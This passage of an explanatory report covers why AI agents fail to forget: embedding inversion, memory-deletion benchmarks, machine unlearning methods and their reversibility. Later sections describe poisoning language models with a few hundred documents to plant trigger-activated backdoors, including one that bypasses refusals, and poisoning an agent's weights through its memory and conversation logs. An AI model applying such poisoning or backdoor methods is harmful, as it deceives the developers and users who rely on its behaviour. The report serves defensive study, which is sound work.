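Vec2Text needs a separate model for each type of vector, trained on about five million pairs of texts and vectors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes ZSinvert, a method that uses one algorithm and one correction model for all types. On emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every type of vector tested.

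Commercial products are vulnerable too. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the model that produced the vectors in BEMULA. The adapted version recovered 47.4% of health-related texts and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capital letters. These texts had 60 to 80 characters, slightly more than the 56 in the user's message about epilepsy and overnight flights.

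Elaasar and Lopes caution that their results come from one attack on selected datasets and don't give a rate for recovering sensitive details. The attacker needs the vectors, which someone chatting with the assistant can't see. But anyone with a leaked copy of the database could try the attack, so deleting a message but keeping its vector is not a safe way to forget it.

### How small misses add up

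Suppose the user's sentence about epilepsy exists in ten copies, and a deletion misses each one 5% of the time. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

or 40%. To bring this below 1%, the software could miss each copy only about once in a thousand deletions.

The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which they often won't be. If a single faulty search caused every miss, all ten copies would survive 5% of the time, and none would survive the rest of the time. A 95% success rate on individual copies is therefore not enough to work out how often the fact is gone.

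### Where a language model helps with deletion

A search for exact words will miss reworded copies, which a language model could help find. Yang compared ways of using a language model on the 385 difficult cases in ForgetEval, a benchmark that also has 1,000 simpler cases made from templates. Unlike BEMULA, ForgetEval calls the memory system's own functions to replace, release or purge a fact. A system passes a case if the top ten search results include the text it should keep and no longer include the unwanted text.

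Some cases test whether a system deletes enough, such as when the same email address appears with different spacing or the same name appears in Greek and Latin letters. Others test whether it deletes too much, for instance by removing "alice.smith@x" when told to purge "alice@x". In a third kind, the system must change one of two facts in a sentence and keep the other.

The table shows the percentage of cases passed by three setups: a store with no language model, a store that uses a language model when saving facts, and the first store with a language model added to choose what to delete.

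| Case | Lethe, no model | Mem0, model used when saving | Lethe, model used when deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same identifier, written differently | 5 | 100 | 92 |
| Same name, different script | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Similar identifiers, only one to delete | 82 | 0 | 79 |
| Two facts in a sentence, only one to change | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| All 385 cases | 63.4 | 43.6 | 91.7 |

A model that runs only when facts are saved can't take later deletion requests into account. It can record that two spellings refer to the same person, but linking similar records also makes it easier to delete the wrong one. Mem0 passed more cases overall with its language model switched off (68.3%) than with it on. Yang ran it on DeepSeek-V3, but the company wrote its instructions for an OpenAI model, so the result with the model on may be worse than Mem0's users would see.

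Matching different spellings doesn't always require a language model. OpenMemory, which uses vector search without a language model, passed 97% of the cases with rewritten identifiers and all of those with different scripts.

Using the model at deletion time handled both kinds of problem, because the model received the request and the candidate records together. This added about $0.17 in cost for the whole set of cases, and each deletion took around two seconds. Searches stayed as fast as before because they didn't involve the model.

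Yang built Lethe, one of the stores he tested, so he has an interest in it scoring well. But his main finding doesn't depend on Lethe. Adding the same deletion step to LangGraph's simple memory store raised that store's score from 62.9% to 93.2%, slightly above Lethe's.

The size of the improvement is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 drafted 253 of the 385 cases and also chose what to delete. Four outside contributors wrote 77 new cases. On these, the deletion step raised the two stores' scores by only 12 and 18 percentage points, compared with 28 and 30 on the original set, and no score was above about 51%. That suggests the 92% and 93% figures are too high for requests the designers didn't anticipate.

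### When several people share a memory

If the travel assistant serves a whole family, the user's sister might ask whether there is a medical reason for avoiding night flights. The assistant has to honour the deletion no matter who asks, and it also has to decide who may see the information that remains.

*GateMem* (2026) tests both with 91 simulated histories from medical practices, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people in each. It asks 2,218 questions and combines three results in one score:

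$$\text{score}=U\,(1-A)\,(1-F)$$

$U$ is the share of legitimate questions the agent answers fully, $A$ the share of restricted questions on which it fails to protect information, and $F$ the share of questions about deleted information on which it fails to forget. Because they are multiplied, an agent can't earn a high score by refusing everyone.

The agent using GPT-5.4 with the whole history in its context failed on 2.3% of questions about deleted information in the medical setting and 11.4% in the household one. A-MEM's failure rate ranged from 6.8% to 37.2%, and reached 69.4% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Questions that invited the agent to confirm a guess were particularly effective at recovering deleted information. In one case, a pharmacist asked whether the deleted instruction had been to ask for a named person after 6 p.m., so an agent that answered "yes" would reveal the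 instruction.

These rates look much better than BEMULA's, but *GateMem* has no control version for each deletion. With GPT-5.4 in the medical setting, Mem0 failed to forget only 5.6% of the time, but it also fully answered only 38.1% of legitimate questions. Some of what it appeared to forget may never have been available to it. The failure rate can also be too high, because it counts an agent as failing if it refuses to answer without saying it has no memory of the information, even if it reveals nothing.

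Stricter access rules reduced leaks but left more legitimate questions without a full answer. One retrieval system took account of who was asking and what that person was allowed to know. In the medical setting with GPT-5.4, it failed to forget 4.0% of the time but fully answered only 37.1% of legitimate questions. With the whole history in its context, the agent fully answered 91.4%. *GateMem* acknowledges that its test covers only what agents reveal in their answers, not whether deleted information is still in a database, summary or backup.

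### Clues that never state the secret

Even if the assistant deletes the March message and everything made from it, other messages may reveal the condition. Suppose the user has also asked about taking lamotrigine through customs, booked a flight around a neurologist's appointment, and requested a hotel away from a nightclub's strobe lights. Lamotrigine treats both epilepsy and bipolar disorder, so the customs question alone doesn't show which one the user has, but combined with either of the other messages it strongly suggests epilepsy.

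Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets of this kind into long simulated conversations. Let $D$ be the messages that state a secret outright, and let each $S$ be a smallest set of other messages that is enough to work it out. Deleting a set of messages $X$ removes the secret only if

$$D\subseteq X\quad\text{and}\quad X\cap S\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } S$$

so the deletion has to include every direct statement and at least one message from each revealing combination. In the example, the combinations are lamotrigine with the neurologist and lamotrigine with the strobe lights. Deleting the lamotrigine message breaks both of them, but deleting only the neurologist's appointment leaves the second intact.

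The researchers measured recovery by asking each memory system about the secret as usual, then giving the same model the surviving clues directly. After they deleted the messages that stated the secret and everything derived from them, the model could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets from the clues, depending on the memory system and model.

They then used the forget request to search for 20 related messages and had a language model choose ten more to delete. Across the five memory systems, the model could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from what was left. With plain retrieval of single messages, the assistant answered 8% to 11% of questions about the secrets when it searched for itself, but 41% to 46% when it was given the surviving clues. Testing only by asking the assistant questions would therefore have made the deletion look far more successful than it was.

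Three well-chosen deletions were enough, on average, to break all the combinations, well within the limit of ten. But the right messages were hard to find. The search that returned 20 candidates found only about half of the clues, because the clues often shared little wording with the request. Deleting all 20 candidates hardly helped, but deleting ten chosen from a wider search of 60 reduced recovery by 13 to 24 percentage points.

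Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to be recoverable from other messages, so these percentages don't show how often this happens to real users. They also gave the model every surviving clue, which makes the test severe.

Images left in memory can also reveal a deleted fact. In *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), asking directly for a deleted fact recovered it less than 1% of the time, but related text still in memory allowed recovery in 18.3% of cases, and remaining images did so in 12.0%. Almost half of the facts recovered from images could not be recovered from text. Deleting items according to their content reduced recovery from images to 2.0%.

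### Deleting a record and understanding a request

Tests of deletion have given the software different amounts of help, which can explain why their results differ so much. In Chen and colleagues' test, the software received the exact string to remove, and removing it left no residue. ForgetEval called a delete function and supplied a name or description, and the best systems passed over 90% of its 385 difficult cases. In BEMULA, the systems received only a message from the user and had to work out that they should delete something, and what to delete. Almost every request failed.

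ForgetEval and BEMULA both tested A-MEM, which has a delete function. When ForgetEval called that function, A-MEM passed 70.6% of the difficult cases it could attempt. However, A-MEM doesn't call the function when it handles a conversation normally. In BEMULA, it fully met none of the 135 requests.

Developers can fix part of this fairly easily. A travel company could connect forget requests to a delete function, or give the user a page where she selects the records to remove. If the software also kept a provenance record, it could then find the summaries and notes made from those records. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes DeLLM, a memory design that uses a provenance graph to do this. The same method could help a company that must delete a customer's records under a legal right to erasure, but it would not remove anything the model learned in training.

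Provenance doesn't help with the question about lamotrigine, because the user wrote it separately and the assistant didn't derive it from the March message. Before deleting the question, the assistant could show it to her and ask whether her request covers it, since she may still want the customs advice. But first the assistant has to find the question and recognise what it reveals.

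## Can knowledge or poison be removed from a model's weights?

If the travel company trained the model on conversation logs that included the user's March message, deleting every record of her epilepsy from the assistant's memory doesn't change the model's weights. To remove what the model learned from the message, the company would have to make the model unlearn it, as though the message had never been in the training data.

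Current methods can often stop a model from giving an answer, but they are much worse at keeping that answer from coming back. The effects of poisoned training data are even harder to remove, because the developer seldom knows which examples were poisoned.

### Retraining without the data

The surest way to forget some data is to train a new model without it. The data to remove is the forget set, $D_f$, and the rest of the training data $D$ is the retain set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use retraining to define exact unlearning. If $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, unlearning is exact when

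$$U\big(A(D),D_f\big)\ \overset{d}{=}\ A(D\setminus D_f)$$

The $d$ means both sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two models retrained on the same data will differ slightly. The definition requires that nobody could tell from the weights whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. It isn't enough for the unlearned model to give the same answers as a retrained one to a list of test questions.

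Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Developers divide the data into shards, train a separate model on each one, and combine the models' answers, for example by a vote. To remove an example, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it. They also train each model on its shard slice by slice and save a copy after each slice, so they can restart from the last copy saved before the example was used.

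The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining one model, but 20 requests scattered at random would affect about 13:

$$20\,(1-0.95^{20})\approx 12.8$$

The company would also have to store and run 20 models, each trained on only a twentieth of the data. That may be acceptable for a simple classifier, but a language model needs an enormous amount of text to become fluent. A company could instead leave a shared base model alone and train small LoRA add-ons on separate groups of customers. Removing what an add-on had learned would then take little computation, but removing what the base model had learned would still take a lot.

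### Pushing an answer out of the model

Most unlearning methods adjust the trained model and produce an approximate result. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the error can always get larger. Suppose the two-weight model has learned both of its facts almost perfectly, with weights of (2.9, −0.9). A model that never saw the newer fact would have weights of (1, 1) and would give 1 for the input (1, 0). Gradient ascent lowers $w_1$ from 2.9 and continues past 1. By the time $w_1$ reaches 1, the answer to the old input (1, 1) has fallen from 2 to 0.1.

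The gradient difference method adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=-L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each term on the right is the model's average prediction error on that set. In the two-weight example, with small training steps, the old answer is now about 1.2 when $w_1$ passes 1. This is much closer to 2, but training still doesn't stop there. KL-regularised ascent replaces $L_{\text{retain}}$ with the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on the retain set, much like the self-generated replay described earlier.

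Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, write its loss in a form equivalent to

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\Delta$ compares the probability of the unwanted answer $y$ under the new weights $\theta$ with its probability under the original weights $\theta_0$. The strength of the push on each example is $2/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Lin and colleagues give, it starts at 1, falls to 0.24 when $\Delta$ reaches −20, and is about 0.01 at −50. An answer that has already become very unlikely therefore has little further effect on the weights.

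Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal states instead of its answers:

$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the state of a chosen layer when the model reads the text $x$, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push the state in that direction. On text about the unwanted subject, the first term pushes the state towards a meaningless vector that later layers can't use. The second term keeps the states for other text, from the retain set $D_r$, close to those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

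### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly test these methods on three benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Testers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget a few of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the testers can produce the ideal model for comparison by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

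MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model still repeats the text, answers questions about it or reveals that the text was in its training data. It also checks whether the model keeps its other abilities and can cope with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to stand in for dangerous knowledge. A low score suggests the model couldn't help someone make a weapon, but it may only mean the model can no longer pick the right option.

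Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two models with eight billion weights on TOFU, then had them unlearn ten authors. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score on the forgotten authors, then on the other 190. F1 is a percentage that measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: forget / retain | Qwen3-8B: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | 43.6 / 43.4 |
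| Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 32.0 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 21.9 / 24.7 |
| KL-regularised ascent | 47.9 / 50.4 | 16.8 / 19.1 |

The methods either removed little knowledge or did considerable damage. KL-regularised ascent hardly changed Llama but cut Qwen's score on the authors it was supposed to remember by more than half, so a developer can't assume that settings that are safe for one model will be safe for another.

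The forget scores are also hard to interpret. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, after unlearning with NPO, the Qwen model invented an author's childhood and left out both parents' professions, but its answer still scored 22.5%. A score of around 20% may mean that the model remembers nothing about an author. Forgetting can also be uneven, which the average doesn't show. NPO cut Qwen's score on questions about the authors' names from 51.0% to 1.7%, but only from 46.1% to 31.0% on questions about their families, although there were just 10 questions about names and 20 about families.

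### Hidden or removed?

A model can fail all of these questions and still hold the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that separates the two cases. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the right answer had been 1949 instead, and the original model had learned that, the weights after unlearning should look no different. Formally, the weights and the answer $Y$ should share no information:

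$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger looked for leftover information with the retraining test described earlier for ordinary forgetting. They divided unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, into five groups of 157 and made the model unlearn them all. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining couldn't teach the model the answers in the fifth group.

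They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B, and chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy on the fifth group back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still recovered much of what the model was meant to forget.

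The result was different for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. They taught the model the birth years of people with randomly generated names, then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so this is close to what we'd expect if the knowledge were gone. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

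This result could be good news for the travel company, whose model learned about the user's epilepsy through fine-tuning. But it comes from one artificial dataset, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The result also suggests that TOFU, which tests only fine-tuned knowledge, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for other knowledge.

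The retraining test can miss hidden knowledge too. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the others. The test can therefore prove that information was still in the weights, but not that it has been removed.

Recovering unlearned knowledge can take much less effort. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU on WMDP and a new set of biology questions. Rewording a question, or first showing the model five solved examples, could raise its accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Training the model on unrelated data restored almost all of its performance from before unlearning.

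Even compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that protect a model's general ability. The models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. These methods change the weights only slightly to avoid damaging the model, and rounding can erase the changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values become 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place.

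### Making unlearning last

Researchers have since explained some of these failures and found ways to prevent them, but the most convincing fixes require much more than a quick adjustment to a finished model.

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), standard NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where a small change in the weights is enough to undo the unlearning. Developers can prepare for such changes by training against the worst of them:

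$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

In this general form, $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is low when the model has forgotten, and $\delta$ is any change to the weights no larger than $\rho$. Training aims to find weights that still forget after the most harmful such change. Someone who retrains the model for long enough can move the weights further than $\rho$, so the method makes recovery harder but not impossible.

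*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also undo unlearning, and that the mechanism is still poorly understood. The travel company could therefore make its model unlearn the user's condition in July and accidentally restore it in October by training the model on new refund rules. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and found that they tended either to damage the model too broadly or to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising keywords in the prompt.

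Distillation is more promising. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers first used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress a skill, such as Korean in a model that also knew English. They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the first model's outputs. The new model learned the abilities that still showed in those outputs but not the suppressed skill, which was much harder to bring back by retraining.

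Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried adding noise to a copy of the suppressed model and using that as the student. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but leaves the student more to relearn. At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute, which is still far too much for one customer's request.

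*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model built with components called sinks, each of which can be switched off to remove the knowledge associated with it. When the researchers switched off the sink for Harry Potter, prompts optimised to extract the text failed. Under fine-tuning, the model relearned the material at about the same rate as a model that had never seen it, while a standard model that had unlearned the books after training recovered them quickly. Like SISA, this method requires the developer to decide before training which material may later need to be separated, so a sink for Harry Potter wouldn't help remove a user's sentence about epilepsy.

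Developers can also leave the material out of training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in their context, so filtering training data doesn't stop an agent from using what it finds with a search tool. Filtering also can't remove anything from a model that has already been trained, and developers can't know in advance which sentences a customer will later want forgotten.

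### Can unlearning do what policymakers want?

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that policymakers often want unlearning both to remove the influence of particular data from a model and to stop the model from producing particular content. Achieving one of these goals doesn't achieve the other. For example, a model retrained without a novel may still describe the plot because its training data included reviews, while a model that refuses to discuss the novel may still contain it word for word. Neither approach controls what people do with the model's outputs.

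Barez, Fu and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that the same facts about viruses can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and that a model can combine individually harmless facts into something harmful. A forget set broad enough to prevent the harm might also remove much of the benefit.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that suppression may sometimes be enough, because safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. The travel company keeps its weights on its own servers, so a customer can't retrain the model to recover someone else's condition. Deeb and Roger still favour removal because it is hard to measure how well a model resists attacks that extract information, and developers tend to overestimate that resistance. Suppression is much weaker protection for a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune.

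Xu and colleagues suggest making narrower claims. In their framework, a developer says what it set out to remove, which parts of the system it covered, which recovery attempts it tested and how long the result lasted. Someone could check a claim such as "The model no longer stated the condition in these tests, including after the October update," and a regulator could see from it what the developer had not tested.

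Barez and colleagues' objection is weak in the case of the user's epilepsy, because the assistant doesn't need her medical history to be useful to other customers. But Cooper and colleagues' objection applies fully, because retraining without the March message wouldn't stop a model from inferring her condition from her messages about lamotrigine and strobe lights, if those were also in the logs.

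### A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor

People who want information removed from a model can usually say what it is, but an attacker who poisons the training data tries to keep others from identifying the poison. A common form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests.

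In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

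The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Larger models seem to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

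Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the attack's success rate:

$$\text{success}(\beta,n)=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset. With 30 poisoned examples, the formula predicts a success rate of about 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in one of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit their data equally well, so it is safer to rely on the pattern than on the exact numbers. They also tested only simple backdoors. Getting an agent to carry out a complicated attack might take more examples.

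### Further clean training

If training on new material makes models forget, it might also make them forget a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this mostly with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, then kept training the model on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They didn't run this test on the models that produced gibberish.

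Fine-tuning on clean examples was more effective. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Targeted training needed fewer examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers brought the German backdoor's success below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. But the researchers could choose these examples because they knew the backdoor made the model speak German. A company that doesn't know what its model will do when triggered can't do this.

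Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one set of experiments, backdoors that produced gibberish survived further training, while those that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, though those backdoors had been planted by fine-tuning.

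### Removing poison that someone has found

Unlearning may not completely remove the effects of poison even when the company has identified every poisoned example. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods using all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They applied the methods to an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. None of the methods completely removed the effects of the poison across the tests.

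The outcome depended on the attack. When the poison was meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, continuing to train on the clean data repaired most of the damage. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, this training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. The same method usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs, but overall accuracy still looked normal, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed the failure.

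A common privacy test was also misleading. It guesses whether an example was in the training data from how small the model's error on it is, and it suggested that most of the methods had worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues built a more sensitive test by adding random noise $\xi$ to some training examples and keeping a record of it. For each one, they calculated

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

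where $g$ shows how the model's error changes with small changes to the original, noise-free input, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the noise. If the model has never learned from the noise, these values average about zero. After unlearning, they were still high enough to show that traces of the noisy examples remained.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves the weights further than an equal number of ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more training than the budget allows. It also moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect.

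A version of the two-weight model shows why the direction of the inputs affects whether clean training removes poison. Suppose a clean example teaches the model to give 2 for the input (1, 1), and a poisoned one teaches it to give 4 for (1, −1). Weights of (3, −1) fit both. The overlap between the two inputs is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so further training on the clean example will never change the poisoned answer. The lack of overlap that protects old knowledge from new training also protects poison. In a real model the overlap is rarely exactly zero, which may be why Souly and colleagues saw the German backdoor fade slowly instead of remaining unchanged.

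These are small models by current standards, and the results don't show that removal is impossible for every kind of poison. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the operator had found all the poisoned data, reports that success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of mislabelled images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer maintained the model's accuracy.

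### Removing poison that nobody has found

Even retraining can fail when an operator has found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining without the known manipulated examples didn't remove the harm, even when the operator had identified 80% of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the remaining poison teaches the new model the trigger again.

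Retraining without the unwanted data is the ideal way to make a model forget known data, but hidden poison stays in the training set and can teach the model the attacker's behavior again. If an attacker plants 1,500 documents and the company finds 80% of them, 300 remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough to poison a model in tests by Souly and colleagues.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding all the poisoned examples, because they share a trigger. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set, here the known poisoned examples, than to the remaining data. It identifies these weights using Fisher information, which EWC uses to protect the weights that matter most to old knowledge. If the unknown examples depend on the same few weights as the known ones, shrinking those weights disables the backdoor.

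*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed one type of backdoor when the operator had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was among the methods that failed to remove subtler poisons in Pawelczyk and colleagues' image tests, even when every poisoned example had been identified. SSD appears to work best when a backdoor depends on a small, distinct group of weights, but an operator can't know in advance whether that is the case.

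To use SSD, the company also has to find some of the poison first. When a user makes an ordinary deletion request, they tell the company what to remove, and the company can test whether the model still produces it. But the company may not know a backdoor's trigger or the behaviour it causes, in which case it has nothing to test for.

### When conversations become training data

Attackers can poison an agent's weights through its logs. Anyone can talk to the travel assistant, and the company later trains on what they said. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that made it switch languages, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. If the same holds for the company's logs, adding conversations from more customers won't make the attack less effective.

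However, Souly and colleagues let their attacker write both the question and the answer in each poisoned example. In a real log, the assistant writes the answers, so the attacker first has to make it misbehave, for example by poisoning its memory. If the hotel page puts the false booking provider into many users' memories, the logs will fill with conversations in which the assistant recommends it, and the company will train on them as examples of good service. The recommendation could then remain in the weights after the company has cleaned every user's memory. Souly and colleagues didn't test this route, so it isn't clear how many such conversations it would take to poison the model.

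An imperfect filter may protect weights better than it protects a memory, because one false record in a memory can cause harm, while these backdoors needed dozens of examples. A filter that catches 95% of 90 poisoned conversations leaves four or five, probably too few to work. The attacker could send 20 times as many to compensate, but that could make the attack easier to notice. A company can also limit how much any one account or outside source contributes to a training run.

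If poison gets into the model's weights, the company is in a better position than a developer whose original training data is suspect, because it can keep the base model and a record of which conversations went into each later training run. When it discovers that the hotel page was malicious, it can return to the base model and repeat its fine-tuning without the affected conversations. The same procedure can remove what the model learned about the user's epilepsy. For knowledge the company added, this is exact unlearning, and it requires another fine-tuning run. It fails if the company misses some of the affected conversations or if the poison was already in the base model.

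The company would also have to apply these exclusions to later updates. If it removes the March message from the training set after the July request but leaves the assistant's April reply about "your epilepsy" in the logs, the next update will teach the model about the condition again. The company could avoid most of this work by leaving customers' personal details out of training altogether, because the assistant can look up a seat preference in its external memory instead.

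## Does an agent forget if its memory and its weights are each cleaned?

An agent doesn't necessarily forget something when its memory and its weights are each cleaned. Suppose the travel company deletes every record it can find of the user's epilepsy from the assistant's memory, has the model unlearn the condition, and tests each part separately. The assistant can pass both tests and still mention her epilepsy in August, because information can pass between the memory and the weights, and the assistant can also look things up. Xu and colleagues call it split forgetting when a deletion works in one part of a system but another part still exposes the information.

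### How deleted information comes back

If the company cleans only the memory, backflow can start in the weights. In August the user asks for a flight to Nice. During training, the model learned from the March message that she has epilepsy, so it replies, "I've left out overnight flights because of your epilepsy." The write step saves that reply, which puts her condition back in the memory. The new record is dated August and has no link to the March message, so a provenance search that starts from March won't find it.

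Backflow can also run from the memory to the weights. If the company cleans the weights but misses a summary in the memory, a search returns the summary, the model repeats it to the user, and the conversation goes into the logs. When the company trains on those logs in October, the condition goes back into the weights.

Information left in the memory and the weights can also combine. Suppose the memory still holds the note "avoids night flights for health reasons", and unlearning has suppressed the weights' link between the user and epilepsy without removing it. Neither reveals the condition by itself, but when a search puts the note into the context, the model may recall the epilepsy. Testing the memory and the weights separately can't detect this. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in what it calls backflow.

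Tools can also bring back deleted information when no trace of it remains in the agent's memory or weights. If the user has connected her email account, the assistant might search it for a booking confirmation and open an old letter from her neurologist.

### A definition for the whole agent

Lin and colleagues define forgetting for an agent by how much a questioner can recover through its most revealing route:

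$$\mathrm{Rec}(A)=\sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S(\tau_A(x;c,\alpha))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question about the forgotten information, $c$ is a route (the model alone, the memory or a tool), and $\alpha$ is the questioner's strategy. $\tau_A$ is the full record of what the agent $A$ did, including its searches, and $S$ measures how much of the forgotten information that record contains. The supremum, sup, picks out the highest average over all permitted routes and strategies. The cleaned agent $A^-$ has forgotten if

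$$\mathrm{Rec}(A^-)\le\epsilon_f\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Util}(A)-\mathrm{Util}(A^-)\le\epsilon_r$$

so recovery has to stay below one threshold and the loss of usefulness on everything else below another.

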